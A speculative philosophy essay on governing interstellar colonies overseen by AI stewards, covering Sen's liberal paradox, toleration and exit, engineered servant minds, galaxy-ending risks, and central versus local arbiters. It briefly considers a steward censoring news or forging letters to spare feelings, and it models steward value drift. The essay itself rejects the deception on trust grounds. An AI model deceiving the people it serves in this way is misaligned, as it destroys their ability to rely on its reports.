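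Imagine a rule that takes everybody's ranking of the options and produces a social ranking, with no circles in it, so that there is always a best option to choose. Sen asked the rule to meet three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain (U).** The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- **The Pareto principle (P).** If everybody prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- **Liberalism (L).** At least two people each have a pair of options over which their own preference decides, whatever the others think.

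L is meant for private matters, such as whether to read a certain book. Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions.

The two-colony case shows why. There are three options. In a, only Near makes servant minds; in b, only Far does; and in c, nobody does. Near ranks them c, a, b, because it would prefer that nobody make servant minds, but would rather make a few itself and treat them with great care than have Far make billions. Far ranks them a, b, c, because it has become so keen to spread its way of life that it would give up its own servant minds if Near took up the practice. The notation $x \succ y$ means "x ranks above y".

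1. Options a and c differ only in what Near does, so Near decides between them: $c \succ a$.
2. Options b and c differ only in what Far does, so Far decides: $b \succ c$.
3. Both colonies prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle: $a \succ b$.

Together these give $a \succ b \succ c \succ a$, so whichever option the steward picks, another ranks above it.

The general proof has three cases. Suppose that Near decides between x and y, and Far between z and w. If these are the same pair, the colonies produce a contradiction whenever they disagree about it. If the pairs have one option in common, the argument above applies. If all four options are different, suppose Near ranks them w, x, y, z and Far ranks them y, z, w, x. Near's right gives $x \succ y$ and Far's gives $z \succ w$. Both colonies prefer y to z and w to x, which completes another circle, $x \succ y \succ z \succ w \succ x$. Condition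 U allows such rankings.

In Sen's own example, a man called Prude and a man called Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a blog post about the philosopher G. A. Cohen's discussion of Sen, suggests a more natural reading that doesn't depend on there being only one copy, in which Prude will read the book only if nobody else does.

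The colonies also have a fourth option, d, in which both of them make servant minds.

| | Far makes none | Far makes them |
|---|---|---|
| **Near makes none** | c | b |
| **Near makes them** | a | d |

Suppose Near puts d last, and Far puts it first. Near then prefers not to make servant minds, whatever Far does, and Far prefers to make them, whatever Near does. If each follows its own preference, they end up at b, although both prefer a. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Adding the fourth option hasn't removed the circle, because a, b and c still rank as before.

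This can happen only if both colonies care more about each other's conduct than about their own. In the original dispute, Far just wants to keep its servant minds and doesn't mind what Near does. It therefore ranks no option above b, so there is no option that both colonies prefer to b. The steward still faces a conflict between Near and Far, but its principles don't contradict each other.

A steward can't count on this lasting. Its common code might give every lineage control over its own affairs and also rule out any outcome if everybody prefers another. These two rules conflict under the preference rankings Sen describes. The code has to work for populations that will have grown apart for thousands of years, and nobody can say in advance which rankings they will have, so the steward can't dismiss Sen's rankings as contrived, as one could on Earth.

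### Ways out of the circle

The simplest way out of the circle is to weaken the right. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, two of Sen's early critics, held that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice where one person's choice affects the welfare of others. Far's choice upsets Near, so Far would have no right to make it. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called what remains of liberty an "empty box". It would protect an action only if nobody objected, so any lineage could take away another's freedom by objecting.

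The steward could instead keep the rights and give up the Pareto principle where the colonies agree only because each wants to change the other. Both prefer a to b, Near because it thinks there would be fewer victims in a, and Far because it thinks it would have won a convert. It would be odd for a steward to treat this as common ground. In a later essay, *Rights*, Sen (1996) observes that the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity".

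This escape also has a drawback, which Sen accepted: the steward would sometimes refuse people something that every one of them wants. By 1976 he was writing of "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule", as Chang quotes him, though he also granted that there is something very central in the idea that a community can't reject its own unanimous preferences. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson from similar conflicts, arguing that one should give up a principle of fairness if it sometimes makes everybody worse off. But Near would be better off in option a only in the sense that it ranks that option higher, and it would get it by doing something it considers a grave wrong.

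A gentler version is to hope that people stop meddling. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. The steward could encourage this, but if Far is free only while Near stays tolerant, Far isn't free in the republican sense, which means not living at somebody else's mercy. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* shows that this kind of freedom also runs into a version of Sen's paradox, and argues that restricting the preferences people may have isn't an easy way out.

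Contracts are another way out. Chang argues that liberal rights should be alienable, so that those who hold them can trade them away. Near could promise to make servant minds if Far promised to stop, and they would reach outcome a by free agreement, without anyone overruling them. But the minds would have had no say in the bargain, and both colonies would have a reason to break it, since Near would rather stop too once Far had stopped, and Far would rather start again once Near had started. Each would need fifty years to notice that the other had cheated.

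Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's account of rights often conflicts with our intuitive view of them, and propose describing rights as a game in which a right is a set of actions that its holder may choose from. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal*, an essay on the economist James Buchanan, explains why this avoids the contradiction. If rights let people dictate how society ranks the outcomes, there would have to be several dictators. If each person only chooses among their own permitted actions, the outcome results from their combined choices, and nobody chooses it as a whole or has to rank outcomes for everyone.

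This suits local stewards well, because the one in Far can protect Far's choices without working out a ranking for every inhabited system. The game removes the contradiction from the theory, but the colonies still end up at b when both would prefer a. That seems a minor loss here, because they miss out only on an exchange in which each does what it least wants to do in order to change the other.

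Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung proved that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even in a theory of rights that allows for different perspectives. Some philosophers had hoped that such a theory would ease the conflict, since people can describe the same events in different ways. Far, for example, may not think of its minds as servants at all. Better translation between lineages could clear up misunderstandings, but it wouldn't guarantee a way out of the circle.

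The steward could also try to choose the rights well from the start. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights that all members of a community agree to in a constitution. These can lead to a similar paradox, but if the constitution protects well-chosen actions, the paradox will be unlikely and the losses small when it does occur. The actions to protect are those that matter a great deal to the people who do them and very little to anyone else. The people writing a common code would have to predict which actions will meet that test for people who won't be born for thousands of years, and they might well not think of servant minds.

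### If Near never finds out

Near knows about Far's practice only from messages, which a steward probably relays. Suppose the steward withheld only that news. Near would believe that no one makes servant minds, while Far kept making them. Would Near have lost anything?

If only experiences can make a life better or worse, Far's continuing has not made anyone's life in Near worse, because their experiences are the same as they would be if Far had stopped. On this view, the servant minds are also easy to deal with, since they enjoy their lives, and the steward could settle the whole dispute by not telling Near that Far has continued.

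Economists usually define welfare differently. Chang notes that they equate a person's utility with the satisfaction of that person's preferences over states of the world. Near prefers a world without servant minds, so by this definition it is worse off from the moment Far begins making them, even if Near never finds out.

Even without censorship, light delay makes the two views disagree about when Near's loss occurs. Suppose Far makes servant minds from year 0 to year 30, then stops permanently. Near hears of the beginning in year 50 and of the end in year 80. If only experience matters, Near's loss falls entirely between years 50 and 80, after Far has stopped making such minds. If the state of the world matters, the loss ran from year 0 to year 30 and ended 20 years before Near heard of the practice.

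A more personal case makes the experience view hard to accept. A settler in Near leaves a grown daughter at home, and the daughter dies a year later. The steward forges cheerful letters from the daughter for the rest of the settler's life. The settler is happy, but most people would say that something has gone badly wrong for her, and that she would agree if she knew. The experience view can explain part of what is wrong. A steward that forges letters to spare people's feelings will eventually do it when they need the truth, and once they suspect this, they can't rely on any of its reports. But if the settler never suspects, the view still implies that she lost nothing.

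The other view has trouble with preferences that have nothing to do with the holder's own life. Somebody in Near might briefly wish a passing ship good luck and then forget about it. If the ship arrives safely 200 years later and 50 light-years away, it is hard to believe this made the person's life any better. One could reply that only preferences about one's own life affect one's welfare, so the settler's preference about her daughter would count but the wish for the ship wouldn't.

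Near's wish about Far would mostly not count either. An exception might be someone who had spent a lifetime campaigning against servant minds, since the failure of that work is a fact about their own life. Far's practice doesn't seem to harm anyone else in Near. This doesn't do much to answer Near, though, because Near never claimed to be harmed. It objects to what Far does to the minds, and hiding them from Near does not help the minds.

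The steward can find out which kind of complaint Near has by openly offering to delete the news from Near's records and, with everyone's consent, from their memories, while Far carries on as before. Williams's majority might accept such an offer, since their complaint was about knowing that the minority was there. If Near accepts, an arrangement exists that satisfies both colonies, and Near has chosen it with full information, much as a patient can ask a doctor not to reveal a test result. If Near refuses, it cares about what happens in Far, and the two colonies want incompatible things.

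## Toleration and its limits

Suppose Near refuses the offer to forget about Far's servant minds, so no arrangement satisfies both colonies. The steward can either tolerate the practice, leaving Far alone despite the case against what it does, or forbid it for everybody. Home can't settle such cases one at a time, because a ruling reaches Far decades too late, so anything the steward forbids has to be in the common code from the start.

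A practice might belong in the code because it harms people inside a lineage, because they can't escape it, or because it endangers other systems. Political philosophers have argued for decades about harm and exit, mostly in relation to religious and ethnic minorities.

### Harm inside a lineage

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives a very permissive answer. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Each community may enforce its own way of life on its own territory, however illiberal, as long as its members are free to leave. A steward that followed Kukathas would make sure people could leave Near and Far, and otherwise let each treat its own people as it liked.

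Kukathas wants people to be able to live by their own consciences. Will Kymlicka, another political theorist, starts from autonomy, a person's ability to question the life they were born into and choose a different one. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), a review of Kukathas's book, explains how these starting points lead to different rules. Kymlicka would protect a minority culture, but he wouldn't tolerate a group that restricted religious freedom or denied girls an education. Kukathas would leave such a group alone because he treats toleration as a first principle.

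*Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* argues that liberals who start from autonomy and liberals who start from toleration both have to make concessions, which might blur the distinction between them. For example, people who can't imagine another life can't really decide to leave, so a steward that relies on exit has to care about autonomy too.

Robert Nozick proposed a similar scheme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought no single kind of society would suit everybody, so the best utopia is a framework in which people found, join and leave communities as they please. He imagined that anyone could create a world by thinking of it, and that its inhabitants could do the same and move out. Such a world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another they would rather live in. Nobody would stay to be exploited, because some other world would offer them better terms. Nozick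 admitted that real people need time and money to learn about other communities and move to them, and that some communities would keep their members ignorant. The distances between stars would make both problems far worse.

John Rawls took a middle position in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he asked how liberal peoples should treat societies that aren't liberal. He thought they should tolerate a "decent" society as an equal. A decent society doesn't attack others, its leaders consult every group and answer dissent, and it secures a short list of human rights:

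- life, including the means of subsistence
- liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough freedom of conscience for people to have their own religion and thoughts
- personal property
- formal equality, so that the law treats similar cases alike

This list doesn't include the right to vote. A colony could be a monarchy or have an official religion and still be decent, and nothing on the list obviously rules out either colony's way of raising children.

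Others would ask for more. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends keeping liberal institutions through periods of radical change. Marx saw real dangers in industrialism and predicted a crisis, but LawAI argues that liberal institutions steered the early industrial nations away from the worst outcomes. If that's right, a colony with free contracts and elections might be better at correcting its own mistakes. But the history of a few countries over two centuries is weak evidence about populations with different biology. Elections might also change little on Far, where the servant minds would presumably vote to go on serving.

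### Defining torture and slavery

Even a short list of bans needs definitions. The AI Futures Project, a research group whose ideas on space governance Forethought draws on, would forbid torture and slavery everywhere, but concedes that advanced AI may have to think hard about precisely what these bans cover. For instance, it isn't clear exactly what makes an experience bad, or whether a painful one is acceptable when a very good life depends on it.

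One critic replied that such bans are poorly defined and far from sufficient. Another asked why AI, if it can work out what counts as torture, shouldn't solve the rest of moral philosophy before anyone negotiates over space. The group answered that AI might well be able to solve nearly all of these problems and that people should basically let it, but that making AI that good at philosophy could be very hard.

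A steward's choice of definition can decide a dispute. If slavery means that one person owns another, the servant minds are slaves whenever Far treats them as property. If it means working against one's will, they aren't. Near would insist on the first definition and Far on the second. The definition of torture raises the same problem. If torture means severe suffering inflicted on purpose, Far could accuse Near of torturing children by shutting them alone in their own heads. If the victim must also object, designers can evade the ban by creating victims who don't object.

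The critics are right that these words can't be defined without taking sides, but a code only has to be neutral among the ways of life the steward means to tolerate, which don't include torture. A narrow definition helps keep it neutral among those. The code could ban deliberately causing agony that the victim wants to stop and that serves no purpose of the victim's own. This would prohibit a lineage from building a hell for its heretics without restricting how either colony raises its children. It wouldn't cover the servant minds, so any protection for them has to come from another rule.

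### When the next society is centuries away

Kukathas relies on people's freedom to leave a community for much of the protection that other theories give them through rights. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue that the freedom to leave doesn't protect it adequately.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised a related objection in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. In many groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up learning that their role is to obey. By the time a woman might want to leave, she may have children, no money, and little idea of how else she could live. This also gives her less influence within the group, because nobody has to worry that she will leave.

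In *Multiculturalismo e femminismo*, the Italian edition of a 1997 essay, Okin complains that defenders of group rights pay little attention to the home, where people first form their sense of themselves. She cites the elderly leader of a small polygamous Jewish community in Yemen, who said that if the community moved to Israel, the men would lose control of their daughters, wives and sisters. The community could move, but the women who stood to gain from moving did not make that decision.

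Kukathas would reply that how much people would lose by leaving affects whether they choose to leave, not whether they're free to. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similarly strict view of what a group owes its former members in 1970, when it refused two expelled members of a Hutterite colony, a religious community that holds its property in common, a share of the colony's assets. Leaving a space settlement with nothing could be more dangerous than leaving a Canadian farm with nothing, because the group may own the air.

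A right of exit also depends partly on the society that a person would enter, as the editors of the volume containing Kukathas's *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013) observe. Kukathas wrote in 1992 that the most important condition for real freedom of exit is a wider society open to people who leave. If there were only closed tribes, people would have to choose between conforming and living in the wilderness.

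Interstellar colonies are close to that situation. Somebody in Far who would rather live at home would have to travel for 200 years at a fifth of the speed of light. Asking first whether she would be accepted would take 80 years, and if she leaves without asking, her latest news from home will be 240 years old when the ship arrives. Unless she can sleep through the voyage or live as long as people in Near do, only her descendants will get there.

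She also couldn't get enough energy for the trip. At that speed, each kilogram of the ship has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy. With ten tonnes of ship per passenger, moving one person takes about 3% of the energy the world now uses in a year, not counting the energy needed to brake. If people could be uploaded and sent as data, the trip would take only 40 years and far less energy, but she would have to believe that the copy was still her. So the right to leave for another star is worthless to nearly everyone.

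A separate community in the same system would be much more useful. Suppose Far's local steward maintains a habitat a few months' travel away, with its own air, power and farms, where the government of Far has no authority. Anyone may move there. If Far had ten million people and one in 100,000 left each year, the habitat would gain 100 people a year and be a small town within two decades. The habitat would meet Kukathas's condition, and Far couldn't force people back by cutting off their air.

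People still have to know that the habitat exists. Nozick pointed out that children should somehow learn what the alternatives are, but that a strict community may think it vital to keep them from hearing about a much freer community a hundred miles away. If the steward tells every child in Far about the habitat, it overrules any parents who object.

People in Far would also struggle to decide in private whether to leave. They share thoughts from childhood, so if a woman was thinking of leaving, everyone connected to her might know as soon as she did. If her memories and reasoning partly depend on the group, she could lose part of her mind by leaving. People there could reply that people in Near are no freer, because a brain that grows up alone may never learn to connect.

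Even when the destination is nearby, exit works only if people have some schooling, some privacy, and something to live on when they arrive. These are minimum rights, and a steward that protects people's ability to leave ends up enforcing several that Kukathas hoped exit would make unnecessary.

### Minds that would not leave

A nearby habitat wouldn't change anything for the servant minds, because they would all turn down free passage if Far offered it.

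Kukathas's view seems to permit this arrangement, since Far's servant minds are free to leave and are living as they think they should. The arrangement also passes Nozick's test, because the minds can't imagine a world they would rather live in. But in Nozick's model, people's contentment shows that others treat them well because nobody who stood to gain chose what they want. Far chose what its servant minds want, so their staying is very little evidence of how well Far treats them.

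Cohen argues in *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders* that a liberal state should let people autonomously give up their autonomy, even by becoming slaves or having themselves lobotomised. Nozick also thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. But the servant minds never had any autonomy to give up. Cohen's argument would apply if Far first made minds with ordinary preferences and some of them later asked to become servants. Far could try this, and if hardly any asked, that would count against the idea that the servant minds would have chosen their lives.

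Rawls's list prohibits slavery without making an exception for happy slaves. If Far owns the minds and can sell or delete them, it breaks this rule, however much they enjoy their work. If they can refuse work, own property and have their complaints heard, but never want to refuse, they're closer to very contented employees. The code can require that legal status without settling whether it was wrong to design their preferences. Near would still object, but the minds would have some protection if the design failed, as it probably would for some of them over thousands of years.

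Okin's argument seems to fit the servant minds, which are an extreme case of people shaped to suit someone else. But her evidence comes from people who objected to their situation when asked. Women in polygamous marriages in France told reporters that they had barely been able to bear polygamy in Africa and couldn't bear it in France. The servant minds might never complain, even in a century of private interviews with a steward.

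Outsiders can also misread people who seem subordinate. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves at school, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a sign of subordination.

The steward can check whether the servant minds' contentment depends on how Far treats them. Most happy people would stop being happy if someone started beating them, so their happiness is some evidence that nobody is. If a servant mind would be equally happy whatever Far did to it, its happiness isn't evidence of good treatment. The code could therefore require that any mind people create be able to notice mistreatment and object to it. Far could still keep servants under that rule, but it would have to make them capable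 of unhappiness, which is an awkward thing to require.

### When to intervene

Even if a lineage breaks the code, intervening may not be right. Rawls imagined a society like the Aztecs' that threatens nobody else but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of its young. He thought outsiders should try persuasion and sanctions first, and could then use force if the abuses were grave enough. Sanctions would hardly work on Far, because Near has almost nothing to withhold except its messages. If persuasion fails, only force is left, and it may not succeed against a well-defended system.

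Parekh thinks that demanding reform as a condition of group rights, which he believes Okin favours, would be "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive". Intervention can also hurt the people it's meant to help, especially if it comes late. During the 1980s, France quietly let immigrants bring in more than one wife, and Okin cites an estimate of 200,000 polygamous families in Paris. The government then decided to recognise only one wife per husband and treat the other marriages as void. Okin asks what would happen to the other wives and their children.

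An order to end Far's practice would raise the same problem. By the time it arrived from home, 80 years after the practice began, Far might have billions of servant minds. Deleting them would kill them, and redesigning them to want something else would impose new preferences on them, which is much of what Near objects to. They might be miserable with nobody to serve. The least harmful order would let the existing minds carry on but forbid Far to make any more.

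A rule adopted before the first servant mind existed would avoid most of these problems. Settlers could also read it before they boarded and decide whether to go. Their consent counts for less with each generation, since their descendants never had the choice, but it still gives the rule more legitimacy than an order sent from home later would have.

### Harm to other systems

The case for interference is much stronger when one system endangers the others. Forethought lists three things a rogue system might do: race to grab resources and waste many of them on the way, create astronomical amounts of suffering, or start a catastrophe that spreads through the galaxy. If the suffering affects nobody outside the system, the reason to forbid it is the harm to its victims. A race for resources affects others, including anyone who hoped to settle the same stars later. A catastrophe that spreads could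 end every lineage, including those that had nothing to do with it.

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that such a catastrophe becomes almost inevitable once there are enough independent civilisations. Settling other stars protects humanity from local disasters, such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war. It doesn't protect against hazards that spread by themselves:

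- **Self-replicating machines** could travel from star to star, copying themselves and attacking any civilisation they found.
- **Strange matter** is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact.
- **Vacuum decay** would happen if empty space could fall into a more stable state. The change would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

Only one system has to start such a catastrophe. Suppose each of N systems has a chance p of starting one in a given century, and the systems are independent of each other. The chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one does is

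$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If p, each system's risk per century, is one in a million and there are a million systems, the combined risk is 63% per century. Over two centuries it's 86%, and over five it's more than 99%. To get the combined risk down to 1% per century, each system would have to reduce its own risk to one in a hundred million.

With only home, Near and Far, it would take about 23 million years for the total risk to reach 50%. The two colonies alone therefore add very little danger, and the argument is about a settled galaxy. But their own colonies may inherit the code they start with.

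Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end astronomical suffering. Someone in Near might believe that Far was torturing billions of minds, see no other way to stop it, and decide that an empty galaxy would be better. Stone therefore thinks a galactic government would also have to prevent suffering on that scale. He considers leaving a back door through which people could end everything if the government failed to do so.

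#### Whether the hazards exist

Stone gave two probabilities for each of ten hazards, one that it's real and one that it would end a galactic civilisation. They were 50% and 100% for vacuum decay, and 20% and 80% for strange matter. Multiplying each pair and treating the hazards as independent gives a chance of more than 99% that at least one is real and would end such a civilisation. Without self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligence and aliens, the figure falls to about 74%.

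He has since put the probability that galaxy-ending hazards are real at anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on the day. That also caps the chance that they cause a catastrophe, however many systems there are and however long they last, since they can't cause one if they don't exist.

One reader objected to the 50% figure for vacuum decay because the survey behind it had asked whether decay was possible in principle, and respondents thought it much less likely that anybody could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything that physics allows. The reader answered that we can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

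#### Whether anyone could defend against them

Several readers thought an advanced civilisation could defend itself against self-replicating machines by spotting and destroying them early. One pointed out that a long-range attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small target, so defenders can protect things by moving them unpredictably. Stone used to believe attackers would always win in the end, but he now thinks physics favours defence.

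Nobody has proposed a way to stop vacuum decay. Ships already travelling outwards at nearly the speed of light might stay ahead of it for a long time, but the settled worlds behind them would be lost. Stone also assumes he has listed fewer than half of the possible hazards. His argument now depends mainly on vacuum decay and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

#### Whether the risks are independent

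The formula assumes that catastrophes in different systems are independent. They may not be, because lineages share an origin and their local stewards may share a design. Suppose there is a 99% chance that every system's risk is one in a hundred million per century, and a 1% chance that every system's risk is one in ten thousand. The average risk per system is still about one in a million, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among a million systems in the first century falls from 63% to about 2%.

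Even the safer case mostly delays a catastrophe, because a total risk of 1% per century adds up to 63% over ten thousand years. For lasting safety, the risk in each system has to keep falling towards zero. That could happen if the lineages' values converged, or if something reliably stopped anyone from starting a catastrophe.

Another reader argued that a superintelligence would already control all settled space by then, so nobody could start a catastrophe. Stone agreed, but he worried about ships that leave before such a system exists, because their descendants might keep spreading without it. Others suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers. In the scenario considered here, every colony has a local steward, so the situation Stone worries about doesn't arise unless the steward fails. But his standard for success is very high. The governing system has to know every route to catastrophe,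 see any activity that might lead to one, and be able to stop it, and Stone says this basically describes God.

### What the common code should contain

Forethought's proposed code protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. The problems with exit and the servant minds are reasons to add a little more. A common code might have five rules:

1. Nobody may build or test anything that could destroy other systems.
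2. Nobody may torture any mind, on the narrow definition of torture.
3. Nobody may own a mind, and any mind that people create must be able to object to mistreatment.
4. Everyone may move to a community in the same system that their lineage doesn't govern, and everyone learns about it as a child.
5. No lineage may take what belongs to another.

Under this code, Far could keep its servant minds if it gave up owning them and made them able to complain. That wouldn't satisfy Near. But an outright ban would forbid every future lineage from designing a mind to enjoy helping others, and the case for that isn't strong enough.

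Some rules need stricter enforcement than others. Forethought suggests very strict surveillance against vacuum decay and much laxer checks on things like taxes. A local steward has good reason to inspect large physics laboratories, since it couldn't undo an experiment that destroyed the galaxy. It has much less reason to inspect homes, because if it overlooks a parent who never told a child about the other community, it can correct that later.

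The code also has to be able to change. Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to update could prevent moral progress, while one that is too minimal or too easy to change would let dangerous people work around it or rewrite it. Some rules could change faster than others. Lineages can spend centuries discussing new rules about how people live, but they can't wait that long to respond to a newly discovered way to destroy the galaxy. Home should warn the local stewards immediately, and only them, because other people could use a description of the danger to cause it. The warning would still take 40 years to reach Far, and somebody there might make the same discovery before it arrives.

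## A single arbiter for all lineages

A common code can forbid torture and dangerous experiments, but it doesn't settle which colony gets an unsettled star. Somebody has to decide disputes like that one. The simplest arrangement is a single arbiter at home. The case for it has four premises:

1. A judge should treat like cases alike.
2. No judge should belong to one of the parties.
3. When one system's conduct affects others, somebody should weigh all the effects together and count each of them once.
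4. Only a single arbiter can do all of this.

Almost everyone accepts that like cases should be treated alike. If Far and some third colony both made servant minds, and one local steward allowed it while the other didn't, the minds would have different rights only because different stewards had judged them. A single arbiter avoids this if it can tell which cases are alike, but that gets harder as lineages diverge. For example, a rule that children must think alone until they are ten would change nothing in Near but would be close to mutilation in Far. A single arbiter also makes the same mistake everywhere, whereas several judges would at least make different mistakes that people could compare.

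Home may want the contested star for itself, because it has a population too and is closer to the star than either colony is. It may therefore not be neutral, even though it looks more neutral than a steward that has spent a thousand years among Far's people. Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, worried about this problem in 1775, when Britain was quarrelling with its American colonies. In *Burke's Speech on Conciliation with America*, he said that Britain had to be the judge, but that being "judge in my own cause" frightened him. An arbiter could avoid the problem by living at a star with no people.

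The argument from spillovers is the strongest of the three. If each colony considers only its own people, none will account for its effects on the others. Forethought suggests that scientific research and defence against aliens might benefit everyone in the galaxy, and that compulsory taxes might be the best way to fund them. Without an arbiter, each colony would prefer to let the others pay.

The weak premise is that only a single arbiter can do all this. Several judges could follow the same rules, recuse themselves from their own lineages' disputes and share their accounts of spillovers. That would take effort, while a single judge gets most of it automatically but causes delay.

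### A ruling on the unsettled star

Suppose that in year 0 Near asks home for the star. In the same year Far, unaware of the request, launches a fleet towards the star at a fifth of the speed of light. Home won't rule until it has heard from both sides.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Near sends its petition, and Far's fleet leaves |
| 12 | Home receives the petition and asks Far for its side |
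| 40 | Home learns that the fleet has left |
| 52 | Home's request reaches Far |
| 92 | Far's answer reaches home, which rules the same day |
| 104 | The ruling reaches Near |
| 110–119 | The ruling reaches the star |
| 132 | The ruling reaches Far |
| 150 | Far's fleet arrives at the star |
| 172 | Home learns whether Far accepts the ruling |

If home gives the star to Near, the news reaches the fleet at least 25 years before the fleet lands. By then the ships may not have enough fuel to go anywhere else, and unless the passengers live very long, they aren't the people who decided to leave. Sending them away could kill them. A kind arbiter would probably let them stay and compensate Near in some other way, which would reward launching early. A fleet travelling faster than about 27% of the speed of light would avoid this problem by reaching the star before the ruling.

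If Far refuses to give up the star, home finds out in year 172. Ships sent then at a fifth of the speed of light arrive between years 262 and 307. By that time Far's settlers will have been there for more than a century, and at Far's usual rate of growth they will have at least tripled in number. If defenders have the advantage in space, home would also lose the fight.

Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* compares this kind of government to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery, and asks what the point would be of living under it. That's a good objection to relying on a distant arbiter for protection, but a weaker one to relying on it to decide ownership. Courts on Earth sometimes take years to decide who owns a piece of land, and the decision is still worth having because the land is still there. The star will still be there too, and a ruling in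 year 92 could determine how the colonies divide it for the next million years.

Home could save 80 years by ruling in year 12 without waiting for Far, but Far would then lose the star without being heard. A better option is to send a small ship with a local steward to the star as soon as the petition arrives. At a fifth of the speed of light, the ship would get there between years 102 and 147, just ahead of Far's fleet, and the steward could hold the star in trust until the ruling arrived. This works only because the steward can act for home at the star, so even a single arbiter depends on local stewards.

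### What would make a ruling fair

Home also needs a standard to judge by. It could aim for the greatest total welfare, give each lineage equal weight, or look for terms that everybody would accept if they didn't know which lineage was theirs. These standards lead to different results in the dispute over Far's servant minds.

Suppose Near and Far have a billion people each, and Far also has ten billion servant minds. If each mind gains as much from its life as one person in Near loses from knowing about the practice, total welfare favours Far by ten to one. Maximising total welfare would also require home to tell Far to make as many minds as it can, and to tell Near to start making them too. Far could also win later disputes simply by creating more minds.

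Giving each lineage equal weight would protect Near from being outvoted 7,000 to one, but here it produces a tie. Home's people could break the tie, but home would then be a party to the dispute. The servant minds aren't descended from settlers, so they would have no vote in a case about their own existence. If home counted them as a lineage anyway, they would vote with Far, because Far designed them to like their work.

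In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls popularized the idea of choosing terms without knowing who you will be, which he called the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar device in the 1950s, thought that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose whatever gave the highest average welfare. Rawls thought they wouldn't gamble with their whole life, and would instead make the worst position as good as possible.

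If the people behind the veil knew only that they would live in Near or Far, they would probably let each colony run its own affairs, since losing your way of life is worse than disliking somebody else's. But ten in every twelve of them would turn out to be servant minds. On Harsanyi's view, they would mostly want to know how good an ordinary servant's life is, while on Rawls's they would worry about the mind whose design went wrong, so that it hates its work and can't say so. Both views support the common code's rule on created minds.

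The veil is the most useful of the three standards for this dispute, as long as the servant minds are behind it too. But Home's ruling decides whether future servant minds will exist at all, and nobody can imagine turning out to be someone who never exists. It's also unclear whose preferences the people behind the veil should use to judge a servant mind's life. They would be content with that life if they used the mind's own preferences, but might find it degrading if they used ours.

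#### Comparing unlike minds

Adding up welfare requires a common unit, and preferences don't supply one. If a function u describes what a mind prefers, including how it chooses between gambles, then so does

$$au + b$$

for any positive number a and any number b. Doubling a doesn't change a single choice that the mind would make, but it doubles the mind's weight in the total.

In the example above, suppose one servant mind's gain is worth k times one person's loss in Near. Leaving aside what Far's people gain, the practice raises total welfare if 10k is more than 1, so the ruling depends on whether k is above 0.1. Home could watch the minds' choices for a century and still not know whether it is.

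One fix is to put every mind on the same scale, with 0 for its worst possible outcome and 1 for its best. But then a mind that can feel only faint pleasure and displeasure counts as much as a person who can feel agony. Another fix is to compare brain activity. That works tolerably among humans because our brains are so similar, but the lineages' brains are becoming less alike. A joy shared by ten connected children in Far might count once or ten times. If a servant mind runs a thousand times as fast as a human one, an hour of its contentment might count as an hour or as six weeks.

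Local stewards might answer these questions in ways that suit their own lineages, which is a reason to have one arbiter choose a single set of answers. But that arbiter could get k wrong by a factor of a hundred for everybody. Home could reduce this danger by ruling only where the result holds for a wide range of values of k. A ban on torture meets that condition, but a ruling on servant minds that relies on total welfare may not.

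### Old facts against drifting values

A distant arbiter relies on outdated information. A local steward avoids this problem, but its goals may slowly become wrong. A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published result, compares these two errors.

Suppose conditions in a colony change every year by a random amount that averages zero and has variance σ². Variance measures how widely the changes spread. If each year's change is independent of the others, the variances add up, so after n years the expected squared change is nσ². The colony is D light-years from home. Its facts take D years to reach the arbiter and the ruling takes D years to come back, so the ruling rests on facts 2D years old. Its expected squared error is

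$$E_{\text{arbiter}} = 2D\sigma^2.$$

The local steward sees conditions as they are now, but its values wander with variance τ² a year. It keeps reporting on its own state, and home keeps sending corrections. A correction that arrives today removes all the drift up to the report it answers, which is 2D years old. The drift since then remains:

$$E_{\text{local}} = 2D\tau^2.$$

Greater distance from home increases both errors by the same factor, so it doesn't change which arrangement is better. The local steward does better whenever τ² is below σ². If σ is 1 and τ is a half, the arbiter's error in Far is 80 and the local steward's is 20. In Near, the arbiter's error is 24 and the local steward's is 6.

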